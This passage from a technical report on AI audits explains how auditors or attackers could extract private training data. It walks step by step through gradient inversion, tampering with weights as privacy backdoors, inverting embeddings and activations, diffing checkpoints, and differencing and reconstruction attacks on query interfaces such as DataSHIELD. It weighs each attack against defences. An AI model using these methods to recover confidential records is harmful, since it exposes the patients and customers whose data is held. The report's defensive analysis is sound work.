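The model could still learn from gradients with ten times the largest amount of noise in the table, so a developer might be able to add more noise than the table shows with little harm to training. Kalikman and colleagues did not test the attack at that level. For eight texts, the noise in the table already destroyed most of the content, and a score of 19 may come largely from common words. Noise alone does not provide differential privacy, which also requires a cap on each record's influence.

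Rounding the gradients protects the data even less. When the developer stored gradients with 16 bits per number instead of 32, TIGER's score for four texts fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. Petrov and colleagues had earlier reported scores above 99 for DAGER on two Llama models at 16 bits, so the choice of model and thresholds may partly explain its failure here. Whatever the cause, one attack's failure on rounded gradients is poor evidence that the gradients are safe.

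### Which gradients are dangerous in an audit

Inversion recovers only the data used to compute the gradient. In most audit uses of gradients, including the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, auditors compute them from prompts they already have, so inversion reveals nothing new. These gradients can still help an auditor determine whether a text was in the training data, as the GradAudit experiments showed.

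The risk arises when the developer computes gradients on records that the auditor is not allowed to see. For example, an auditor may want to know which patients' letters most influenced a certain reply, and the developer may return a gradient for each letter. Each gradient then comes from a batch of one, which is the easiest case for all of these attacks. Withholding most of the gradient may not help, because DAGER needs only the gradients of the query weights in two layers.

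Gradients that the developer logged during training are also risky, but the risk depends on the batch size. According to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), the developers of Pythia used batches of 1,024 sequences. At about 2,000 tokens per sequence, each batch contains about two million tokens, around 400 times the hidden dimension of the largest Pythia model. No published attack works at close to that scale, but published attacks can easily handle the batches of a hospital that fine-tunes a model on 16 letters at a time. Large training runs also divide each batch among many processors, so a log of each processor's gradient would reveal more than a log of the average.

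Optimizer state is a less obvious source of gradients. The optimizer is the part of the training software that turns gradients into weight changes, and developers of language models usually use Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Here g is the latest batch gradient, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the old values fade. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the averages together take up twice as much space as the weights, and developers save them in checkpoints so that training can resume smoothly. An auditor who asks for complete checkpoints might therefore receive the averages too.

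No published attack appears to have recovered text from saved optimizer state. Adam saves a running average of gradients, m, and a running average of squared gradients, v. With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the latest gradient makes up only a tenth of m, and the rest comes from earlier batches. For Pythia, v averages over about 20 steps, or some 20,000 sequences. Squaring also removes the gradient's signs, which destroys the structure that the DAGER attack uses.

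The nearest evidence comes from federated learning, where a participant such as a hospital may take several training steps before sending the total change in its model's weights. DAGER still scored 95.4 after GPT-2 had made ten passes through 16 film-review sentences, four at a time. But those steps reused the same sentences, whereas in most training the optimizer state accumulates gradients from new ones.

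In two cases, though, an auditor can recover a gradient from optimizer state with simple arithmetic. Both averages start at zero, so after the first step of a new fine-tuning run, m is exactly 1 − β₁ times the first gradient. An auditor with m from two consecutive steps can also subtract β₁ times the earlier value from the later one, which leaves the latest gradient multiplied by 1 − β₁. If the batch was small, the auditor could then run an ordinary inversion attack. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that consecutive copies of the weights give the exact direction of the optimizer's update, while widely spaced copies give only an approximation.

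### An auditor who can change the weights

The attacks described so far are passive because the attacker uses gradients from the developer's unaltered model. An attacker who can first alter the model can make the gradient much more revealing, because suitable weights stop the records in a batch from mixing in the gradient.

Many networks contain units that output zero unless the weighted sum of their inputs, plus a bias, is positive. A record that leaves a unit at zero adds nothing to that unit's row of the gradient. The records in the earlier example were (2, −1) and (0, 3). If a unit has weights (1, 0) and bias −1, the sum is 1 for the first record and −1 for the second, so only the first contributes to the row. Dividing the row by its bias entry then gives exactly (2, −1), even though the software averaged over both records. An attacker who doesn't know the records can give many units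 different biases, in the hope that some units have a nonzero output for only one record.

*Decepticons* (2022) describes an attack on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A dishonest server alters some of the model's weights before sending it out for training, then recovers large amounts of users' text from the returned gradients, even when those gradients combine several users' data.

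An attacker may be able to recover training data without seeing a gradient. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) tampered with pretrained models so that they could reconstruct individual training examples after a victim fine-tuned one on private data. They also warn that a loose differential-privacy guarantee gives little protection if the starting model is untrustworthy. Another 2024 paper with the same main title used altered weights to make later membership inference more precise.

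An auditor could carry out such an attack if allowed to modify a model, have the developer fine-tune it on confidential records, and get the result back. The auditor might request this to test whether fine-tuning brings back harmful abilities. Changing the weights reveals nothing about the records until the developer uses the modified model on them. *Privacy Backdoors* recommends that developers publish checksums, short fingerprints of a file that change if anyone alters it. A checksum would expose a secretly modified copy of a public model, but when the test itself requires changes, it would not show whether those changes are harmful.

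### Reconstructing data from finished weights

An attacker with only the finished weights has a much harder task. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, nevertheless reconstructed many training images from small networks that sorted pictures into two classes. They relied on the same theory as the ImpMIA membership attack, that a trained classifier's weights approximate a weighted sum of gradients:

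θ ≈ Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ)

Here f is the network's output, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its class (1 or −1), and λᵢ is a nonnegative coefficient. Haim and colleagues' attack has no candidate records, unlike ImpMIA, so it searches for images and coefficients that together reproduce the weights. Only the images nearest the boundary between the classes have coefficients above zero, so the attack can't recover the others.

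A follow-up, *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023), covered models with more than two classes and models trained on 5,000 images, five times the previous maximum. It left text and the more practical kinds of image network for future work.

Even on small networks, an attacker may be unable to tell a real training image from a false one. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many false training sets can satisfy the equation just as well as the true one. For example, two false records, x + αv and x − βv, can replace one real record x if they activate the same units as x and belong to the same class. For some simple networks, the false records can lie arbitrarily far from the real ones. The attacker therefore needs outside knowledge, such as the range of values a pixel can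 take.

The choice of optimizer also makes a large difference. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) trained small networks on 500 images of vehicles and animals, then tried to reconstruct the images without prior knowledge. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy and anything above 0.4 is recognizable. The 30 best reconstructions averaged 0.55 with Muon, a newer optimizer, 0.23 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.14 with Adam. They chose the 30 best by comparing the reconstructions with the training images, which an attacker could not do. They also caution that Adam may not resist other attacks.

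In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) removed much of the uncertainty by giving the attacker every training record except one. For simple models such as logistic regression, a short calculation then recovers the missing record. At the end of training, the gradients of all the records add up to zero (ignoring any penalty on large weights), so the missing record's gradient is minus the sum of the others. If the known gradients add up to (−0.6, 0.3) for the weights and −0.3 for the bias, the missing record's gradient is (0.6, −0.3) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. Dividing the weight entries by the bias entry gives the record's inputs, (2, −1).

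Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network that takes in a model's weights and outputs the missing record. They showed that this can work, and that differential privacy can prevent it with little loss of accuracy. The attack requires knowing all the other training records, which few auditors would. An auditor might come close when checking that a developer had deleted one customer's record from a small dataset, if given the remaining records and the model from before the deletion.

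## What stored activations, example lists and checkpoints reveal

Recovering training records from finished weights is hard, but an auditor may not need to, because the files used in an audit can already contain those records. The developer might supply activations saved while the model processed private text, lists of the passages that most strongly activate part of the model, or copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning. Using public text instead removes some of this exposure, but it also weakens the audit by an amount that depends on the tool.

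### Recovering text from stored activations

Saved activations look anonymous. A layer of Llama 3 8B turns each token into 4,096 numbers, and nobody can read the token off them by eye. Companies that store text in a similar numerical form often assume that this protects it, according to Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*

The form they studied is the embedding, a single vector that represents a whole passage. Search software compares embeddings to find passages with similar meanings. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed how to turn one back into words. Their attack looks for the text x whose embedding φ(x) points in the direction closest to that of the stored embedding e:

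x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same. Nobody can try every possible text, so the attack improves a guess step by step:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess from e.
2. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess.
3. A second model takes the guess, its embedding and the difference from e, and writes a corrected guess.
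4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops getting closer.

On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages word for word, and keeping several candidates in each round raised this to 92%. An attacker must be able to compute embeddings of new texts but doesn't need the model's weights. Longer passages were much harder to recover exactly, but an inexact copy can still identify someone. When Morris and colleagues tried the attack on the first 32 tokens of clinical notes containing invented patient names, it recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

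Newer commercial embeddings are also vulnerable. Even with at most five rounds of correction, Elaasar and Lopes recovered 24.5% of short general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions from an OpenAI model's embeddings. The health instructions were questions to a chatbot, not medical records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to guess.

A language model produces an activation for every token at every layer, which gives an attacker much more information than a single embedding. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard language models two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with matching activations.

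Their algorithm, SipIt, uses the fact that the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. Suppose the attacker has worked out that a text begins with "patient", and the stored activation at the next position is (0.8, −0.3). The attacker runs the model on three candidates:

| Candidate | Activation at the second position |
|---|---|
| patient died | (0.2, 0.5) |
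| patient recovered | (0.8, −0.3) |
| patient left | (−0.1, 0.4) |

Only "recovered" matches, so the attacker adds it and moves on to the third word. At worst, the attacker must try the whole vocabulary at every position, but gradients indicate which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens, this reduced the average time from 65 minutes to 28 seconds. The method also recovered every token from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits, after testing less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

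SipIt requires the weights and the activations at every position of one layer. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who may lack the weights, such as a safety auditor who secretly keeps the activations received for an audit. This auditor can submit their own texts, collect the resulting activations, and train a translation model to turn activations back into text. An auditor who has the weights can use a search like the one in gradient inversion, adjusting dummy token vectors until they produce the stored activations.

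The table compares these attacks. F1 combines the share of original tokens recovered with the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct. A perfect score is 100 for both F1 and ROUGE-1.

| What the attacker has | Length of text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One embedding from GTR, an open model | 32 tokens | 92% of texts exact |
| One embedding from an older OpenAI model | About 81 tokens | 8% of texts exact |
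| Activations at every position, and the weights (GPT-2) | 20 tokens | All texts exact |
| Activations at every position, and the weights (Llama 3 8B) | 4,112 tokens | F1 of 86.9 on one medical prompt |
| Activations at every position, no weights (Llama 3.3 70B) | Long messages about mental health | F1 of 90.8 |
| The last token's activation only (four models) | 16 tokens | ROUGE-1 of 46 to 64 |

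The translation attack works best when the private text resembles the translator's training text. With a translator trained on general instructions, the attack's F1 on Llama 3.3 70B was 90.8 for the mental-health messages but 60.4 for programming problems.

The last row matters because an auditor who trains a probe may store only one activation per text. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to convert that activation into vectors that a second language model could read as a prompt. The reconstructions kept the subject better than the details. In one, the 37th Academy Awards became the 80th, and 18 films became 14. ROUGE-1 fell from about 60 for texts of eight tokens to 36 for those of 64. Storing only the last activation therefore hides much of the wording, but it may still reveal what a patient wrote about. This protection may weaken in future, because the proof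 by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the last activation identifies the whole text in principle, although they left the problem of recovering the text from it efficiently to future work.

Adding random noise has had mixed results. Morris and colleagues found that a little noise cut the word-overlap score of their reconstructions to 13% of its former value while reducing search quality by only 2%, though they did not adapt the attack to the noise. Dong and colleagues found that noise strong enough to stop their translation attack also ruined the model's answers. However, they ran the rest of the model on the noisy activations, which an auditor training a probe on saved copies would not need to do. The developer would have to test how much noise the probe can tolerate.

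As with gradients, inversion is a danger only when the activations come from text that the auditor is not allowed to read. An auditor testing a probe for dangerous requests might ask for activations from real user conversations, and one studying memorization might ask for activations from training documents. A developer who refuses to share the text may agree to share the activations, believing they are safer. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, concluded from experiments on GPT-2 that last-layer activations are as sensitive as the text itself.

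Computing the activations on public text eliminates this exposure. The memorization study would work nearly as well if the developer could identify public documents in the training set. The probe test would be less reliable, because a probe that works on public conversations may miss the slang or disguised requests of the service's actual users, and the auditor couldn't measure how often this happens.

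### Tools that display examples

Some auditors study activations to find out which concepts a model represents. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

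ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two tables of weights, Wₑ and W_d, and the two lists of biases to make the following as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to represent each activation with only a few features.

Features have no labels, so researchers usually work out what a feature represents by running the model over millions of tokens and listing the passages where the feature is strongest. If those passages come from customers' messages, an auditor who reads the list sees the messages without having to extract them from the model. Because these lists collect extreme cases, the list for a feature representing suicidal thoughts could gather the most explicit messages in the whole collection on one page.

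Showing examples from a public corpus avoids this, but it can change what the feature appears to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of a set of neurons. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a Wikipedia dataset described events on particular dates, and those from novels had characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. An auditor who used only one public corpus might therefore give a feature a convincing but wrong label. The same could happen with only private examples, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking several datasets.

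The choice of corpus also affects which features the autoencoder learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders trained on a small chat model's activations, one using text from the Pile and the other using conversations with chatbots. The paper uses each to reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 features to reconstruct this direction better than a single feature from the conversation autoencoder did. An auditor with only the Pile autoencoder could easily miss how the model decides to refuse.

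The conversations in that experiment came from a public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. The first autoencoder did poorly because of the kind of text used, and public text of the right kind solved the problem. Suitable public text may not exist for a model fine-tuned on hospital letters or a bank's internal reports. The auditor might then find a feature that is rarely active on any public text, and could say little about what it represents.

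The experiment used one small model and trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, so chance may explain part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders trained on the same Llama 3 8B activations with different random starting weights shared only 30% of their features. A feature that is missing after a developer switches to public text might therefore also have been missing from a second run on the private text.

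*FaithfulSAE* (2025) tests another substitute, training the autoencoder on text the model itself generates. This avoids the need for an outside corpus and may match the model's training data better than an unrelated one. But the generated text can include memorized passages, so the developer would still need to check the examples before showing them to the auditor.

### Tools that return training records

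Training-data attribution tries to identify the training records responsible for a particular reply. An auditor might use it to find out why a model gives dangerous medical advice, or whether a troubling answer came from a few bad documents. Such a tool is designed to show the auditor those records, including private ones.

One method uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a reply q would change if the developer removed a record z from a training set of n records and trained again:

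change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(q) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

H is the Hessian, the table of curvatures used in the membership attack by Suri and colleagues. Suppose for simplicity that H⁻¹ leaves vectors unchanged, that n is 100, and that the gradient on the reply is (1, 2). A record with the gradient (0.5, 1) scores (0.5 + 2)/100, or 0.025, so removing it would make the reply less probable. A record with the gradient (2, −1) scores zero, so it had no effect. The tool scores every record and shows the auditor the highest-scoring ones.

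Text-matching tools are simpler. They search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the reply and display the documents containing them. They find only shared wording, while influence functions can return a record that shares no phrase with the reply. Both methods can therefore show the auditor more than the model would ever write. A reply that repeats one sentence of a patient's letter could bring up the whole letter, and a question about a rare disease could bring up several patients' letters.

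*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, classifies showing influential records as a direct breach of the training data's privacy. A tool that shows these records can also confirm that a particular record was in the training data. A training record usually has a strong influence on the model's loss on that same record, so an auditor who submits a letter may get the same letter back at the top of the list. This would prove that the letter was in the training data, whereas the statistical tests described earlier give only a probability.

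Returning only the scores and hiding the text can still reveal which records were in the training data. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes an attack that identifies members from their self-influence, the score a record gets when it serves as both q and z. Computing this score takes privileged access to the model and its training information, which ordinary users lack but an auditor with an attribution tool might have.

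Other explanations contain no training records but can still reveal membership. Many show which parts of an input mattered most to a decision, for instance by computing gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part changed slightly. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) was the first extensive study of what explanations reveal about training data. A classifier tends to be most confident on the records it trained on, so small changes to those records barely alter its output, and the numbers in the explanation vary little. An attacker can therefore flag records whose explanations have low variance as likely members. According to *SoK*, two kinds of explanation more elaborate than plain gradients generally leaked less. The survey also cites a case in which a simple model built to explain a complex one exposed members more than the complex model did.

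An auditor who can already compute gradients learns nothing more from gradient-based explanations. These explanations matter when a developer offers them as a safer alternative to white-box access, because they can reveal some of the same evidence about the training data.

Explanations of this kind carry little risk when the inputs are public, because whether a public page was in the training set is rarely sensitive. However, the auditor then cannot examine decisions about real patients or applicants, who may differ from anyone in a public dataset. Substituting public data defeats the purpose of attribution. If a developer limited the search to the public part of the training data, the auditor would never learn that a harmful reply came from a private document, and might blame a public document that had less influence. The auditor could also study a different model trained only on public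 data, but this would test the attribution method and not the developer's model.

### Comparing checkpoints

Comparing two copies of a model saved at different times can show what the developer added in between. Auditors have good reason to ask for both, since the comparison may reveal whether fine-tuning introduced a hidden behaviour or weakened the model's refusals.

Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, studied models that a company regularly retrains on new data. One of their measures, the differential score, adds up how much the probability of each token in a phrase rose between the two versions:

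DS = Σ [ p_new(tᵢ | earlier tokens) − p_old(tᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

Take two invented three-token phrases:

| | Token probabilities before | Token probabilities after | Differential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase from the new data | 0.02, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.80, 0.90 | 1.83 |
| Stock phrase | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.03 |

Like the perplexity comparison described earlier, the score screens out stock phrases, which the old model already predicted well. A second measure, differential rank, counts how many phrases of the same length have a higher score, so the highest-scoring phrase has a rank of zero. An attacker can search for high-scoring phrases without knowing what the developer added. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that such comparisons reveal detailed information about changes in the training data. An attacker can also run the comparison in reverse. If a developer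 retrains a model without one customer's records, the phrases that became less probable may point to those records.

This attack needs token probabilities from both versions but not their weights, so customers of some services can run it too.

Over a short fine-tuning run, a model's weights move roughly against the sum of the gradients on the new data, so an attacker can look for public documents that would have moved them in the same direction. If the weights changed by (0.4, −0.2), a document with the gradient (−2, 1) is a good match because a step against that gradient would move the weights in the same direction. A gradient of (1, 2) is at right angles to the change, so a document with that gradient is not a good match.

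In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) similarly used gradients to select documents from a large public corpus, then trained a new model on them. They judged the match by how close the new model's performance came to that of a model trained on the true data. For a classifier of news articles, randomly chosen documents gave an accuracy of 65% and the selected documents 80%, against a benchmark of 88%. The selection closed about two-thirds of the gap, even when the corpus contained none of the true training documents.

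This attack returns public pages that resemble the private records, not the records themselves. Pages about kidney transplants would suggest that a clinic had fine-tuned its model on transplant patients' records, but wouldn't name any of the patients. The risk is greater for the developer than for the patients, because a competitor could use the same pages to build a similar model.

An auditor can also compare the two versions by running the same text through both and subtracting one set of activations from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that these differences show clear signs of the fine-tuning when its subject was narrow. This would be worrying if a law firm had fine-tuned a model on a single merger, because the subject alone might be confidential.

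Giving the auditor only public text to run through the models doesn't remove this exposure, because the evidence is in the change to the weights. To remove it, the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning on public data and hand over that model instead. The auditor could then check whether the training method is safe, but not whether the private data had made the model that people use behave harmfully. Withholding the earlier checkpoint limits the audit in a similar way, and it doesn't work if the developer started from a public model, because the auditor can download the original.

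## Limiting what auditors can run and take away

Replacing private data with public data makes an audit safer but often less informative. A developer can instead let the auditor test the real model on the real data, but keep both on its own servers, decide which operations the auditor may run, and check the results before they leave. Health researchers have worked under such controls for years, and some of the controls have proved easy to get around.

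### A remote audit, step by step

The search of a private training set by EleutherAI and OpenMined, described in the first section, followed a procedure that would suit many audits:

1. The developer gives the auditor mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents.
2. The auditor writes a test and tries it on the mock data.
3. The auditor submits the code, and the developer's staff approve it or ask for changes.
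4. The developer's server runs the code on the real data.
5. The staff inspect the results and release all of them, some of them, or a summary.

EleutherAI suggests that later projects could examine weights, activations and gradients in the same way. If an audit needs thousands of small tests, staff can't read the code for each one, but the developer can offer a fixed set of calls and have software check and answer each call immediately.

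The trial also showed what an auditor loses by not seeing the data. A search for the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* found 79% of the relevant documents. A search for influenza found 57%, and only 21% of the documents it flagged were relevant. EleutherAI could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant. It could also look at the missed documents and see that many were about commercial products and reagents. An evaluator with only a summary could not have noticed this and improved the search. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a test works before submitting it, and suggests that a developer might release a small sample of documents.

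The auditor also has to trust that the server ran the approved code on the right files. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend checking a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint like the checksums mentioned earlier. The auditor can use a hash to confirm that the model is the one the developer registered for the audit, but not that customers use the same one.

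### Limits on operations

Once an auditor has a copy of the weights, nobody can count, log or block what the auditor does with it. Keeping the weights on the server makes the other limits possible, but by itself it does little more than prevent theft of the model, as the first section explained.

The interface may also reveal the weights. Suppose it returns the input x and output y of a linear layer, where y = Wx. If x has 4,096 entries, the activations at 4,096 tokens usually provide enough equations to solve for W, and that is only a few pages of text. A developer who wants to protect the weights therefore has to block downloads and also restrict which activations the interface returns.

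A list of allowed operations can set different rules for text that the auditor supplies and records that the developer holds. Auditors might be allowed to compute activations and gradients on their own prompts but receive only averages over hidden records. This blocks the most direct attacks described in the last two sections, which reconstruct a hidden record from its gradient or activations. It also barely restricts tests that auditors run on their own prompts.

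These rules don't protect text that the model has memorized. The steering attack on personal data used only text that the model had written, and a membership test uses a passage that the attacker already has. To block membership tests on passages the auditor chooses, the developer would have to withhold the losses and gradients for those passages, but many legitimate tests need them.

An auditor can also obtain a forbidden gradient indirectly. If the auditor is allowed to have the model fine-tuned on a hidden record for one step of plain gradient descent, the change in the weights is the gradient multiplied by the step length. Influence scores reveal the gradient more slowly. If the Hessian is left out of the formula in the previous section, each score gives the auditor one equation about the hidden gradient. Recovering the full gradient would take about a billion scores for a model with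 a billion weights, but only a few thousand for a small classifier.

### Why averages do not hide individuals

Many data services refuse to report on small groups. A minimum group size stops an auditor from asking for the average loss on a single record, but not from asking about two large groups that differ by one record. Suppose the mean loss is 2.5000 over 1,000 records and 2.4985 after the developer adds one more. The new record's loss is

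1,001 × 2.4985 − 1,000 × 2.5000 = 0.9985

or about 1.0. This is called a differencing attack. Because the server rounded both means to four decimal places, the result could be off by 0.1 in either direction. With seven decimal places the error would be at most about 0.0001. An auditor who suspected that the record was a particular letter could then compute the loss on that letter and see whether it matched.

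Rounding the means to two decimal places would defeat this pair of queries, since the error in the extra record's loss would grow to about 10. But rounding offers little protection if the auditor can choose small groups. With groups of 10 and 11 records, the error would be only about 0.1.

Differencing is more dangerous with gradients. The same subtraction applied to two average gradients gives the gradient of one hidden record, the easiest case for the inversion attacks described earlier. The subtraction amplifies rounding errors here too, but TIGER, one of those attacks, still worked on gradients with some noise.

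A limit on the number of queries reduces exposure but still allows a good deal of it. With 100 queries, an auditor could ask about one group of 1,000 records and then about 99 groups that each add a different record, exposing 99 people by comparing the answers. Because one answer may be a single average and another a gradient with billions of entries, a developer would do better to limit how many numbers leave the server than how many queries the auditor runs. The most effective rule against differencing is to fix the groups in advance so that the auditor can't add or remove a record, but then the auditor can't investigate a subgroup that turns out to matter.

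### The reconstruction theorem

A developer might try to stop differencing by refusing any query that nearly repeats an earlier one. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that the problem goes much deeper. Take four patients, A to D, and a server that counts HIV diagnoses only in groups of three:

| Group | Patients with HIV |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 |
| A, B, D | 1 |
| A, C, D | 2 |

No single answer reveals anyone's diagnosis. But replacing C with D lowers the count by one, so C has HIV and D does not. The third answer then shows that A has HIV, and the first shows that B does not.

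Dinur and Nissim proved that something similar works on any number of people, even when the answers are slightly wrong. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with n people who each have a secret value of 0 or 1. The attacker knows everything else about them and can ask how many people in a group have a 1. If the attacker asks this about every possible group and no answer is off by more than αn, the attacker can find all but at most 4αn of the secret values. With errors of up to 5% of n, the attacker can find at least 80% of them.

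In the proof, the attacker picks any set of guesses consistent with all the answers. Suppose the guesses gave a 0 to more than 2αn people whose true value is 1. One of the queries covered exactly that group. The guesses predict a count of zero, but the true count is more than 2αn, so the server's answer must have been more than αn, and the guesses would be inconsistent with it. The same reasoning limits the opposite mistake to 2αn people, so at most 4αn guesses are wrong in total.

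Asking about every possible group among n people takes 2ⁿ queries, or about 10³⁰ for 100 people, so this version is impractical. A second version works with a number of random queries proportional to n, but only if the errors in the answers are much smaller than √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so a server whose counts are accurate to within a few people is vulnerable. The attack also works when the secrets are measurements, such as losses, or when the secret is whether a record is in the dataset.

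*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that many different databases may fit the same set of statistics. This is true when there are few answers. After the first two answers in the table, either A or B could be the other patient with HIV. But those answers had already exposed C and D, so an attacker can do harm without reconstructing the whole database. Cohen and colleagues also warn that preventing reconstruction doesn't necessarily protect privacy. If a server answered every query from a random half of the records, nobody could reliably reconstruct the other half, but its answers might reveal everything about the half it used.

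Checking queries one at a time would not have protected the four patients, because each count looks harmless on its own. A checker that remembers earlier answers could refuse the second query, but it would have to decide each request without knowing what the auditor will ask next. Refusals can also leak information. If the software refuses only when everyone in a group has HIV, the auditor can infer from a refusal that they all do. The developer could instead require all the queries in one batch, but *QuerySnout* (2022) notes that even this is difficult. For exact counts, deciding whether a batch is safe is coNP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Batching also prevents the auditor from following up on a surprising result. The alternative to refusing is to add noise to the answers, which the next section covers.

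### What happened to DataSHIELD

Secure research environments let approved researchers analyse confidential records without taking them away. Many follow the Five Safes. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces the approach back to 2003 and calls it the default framework for governing confidential data. The middle column of the table below follows the definitions in *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*, published by OSR, the UK's statistics regulator. The last column applies them to an AI audit.

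| | In health research | In an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | The data owners approve the research as being for the public good | The audit question needs private data |
| Safe people | Researchers have training and authorization | Auditors have no conflict of interest and have signed a contract |
| Safe settings | The computer system prevents unauthorized use | The server offers only approved operations |
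| Safe data | The owner treats the data to protect confidentiality | The developer removes names, and uses public text where it will do |
| Safe outputs | Staff screen the results | Someone checks results before they leave |

DataSHIELD, a free program for analysing health records held at several institutions, enforces many of these rules automatically. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe its defences in *DataSHIELD*. Researchers can call only approved functions, none of which displays individual records. By default, the server won't return a table with a cell that represents fewer than three people, though many data owners elsewhere require five or ten. It blocks any regression in which the number of unknowns exceeds about a third of the number of people, since a model with too many unknowns can reproduce individual values.

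These rules did not stop Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*. They used only means and covariances, which are among the most ordinary statistics in research. A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let x be the hidden values for n patients, and let y be a list of n numbers that the attacker invents and sends to the server. The definition of covariance can be rearranged as

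Σ xᵢyᵢ = (n − 1) · Cov(x, y) + n · Mean(x) · Mean(y)

From what the server reports, the attacker learns a weighted sum of the hidden values and can choose the weights. Suppose there are two patients. If the weights (1, 2) give a sum of 82 and the weights (2, 1) give 74, the patients' values must be 22 and 30. With n patients, the attacker needs n different lists of weights.

Huth and colleagues tried this attack on 250 body-mass measurements from a synthetic training dataset and recovered every one to within 2 × 10⁻¹². Minimum group sizes didn't prevent it, because every calculation covered all 250 patients. Adding random noise didn't stop it either, because DataSHIELD set no limit on the number of queries, so an attacker could repeat them and average out the noise.

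Having staff review submitted code does not fully solve the problem. Other platforms let researchers write their own models, and Huth and colleagues showed that the covariance could be hidden inside an ordinary linear regression. To catch this, the reviewer would have to notice that the researcher had supplied one of the regression's two variables. An auditor could do the same in an AI audit by asking to correlate the loss on hidden records with a list of "risk scores" that the auditor had supplied.

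After Huth and colleagues contacted them, DataSHIELD's developers agreed to block the functions that made the attack possible. The current default setting, "banana", blocks eight functions that an attacker could use to send or generate known lists of numbers. A stricter setting also blocks functions for selecting, combining and recoding records, which an attacker could use for differencing. The default allows these, presumably because researchers need them for ordinary work.

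DataSHIELD also logs every command. Avraam and colleagues point out that the log can't expose a single-step attack, which looks like normal analysis. Software could, however, search the log for the patterns left by attacks with many steps, such as 250 covariances in a row. They were still developing a system to block such sequences as they happen. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* defends the existing approach on the grounds that its authors know of no malicious attack of this kind and that the logs would identify the culprit, who could lose access. Like a contract, that threat would not deter a thief using someone else's account. The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence of safety if nobody searches the logs.

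DataSHIELD's logs go to the institution that owns the data, which in an AI audit would be the developer under examination. The developer could then see what the auditor was looking for and prepare the model for it. An independent body could hold the logs instead and open them only if it suspected misuse.

### Checking what leaves

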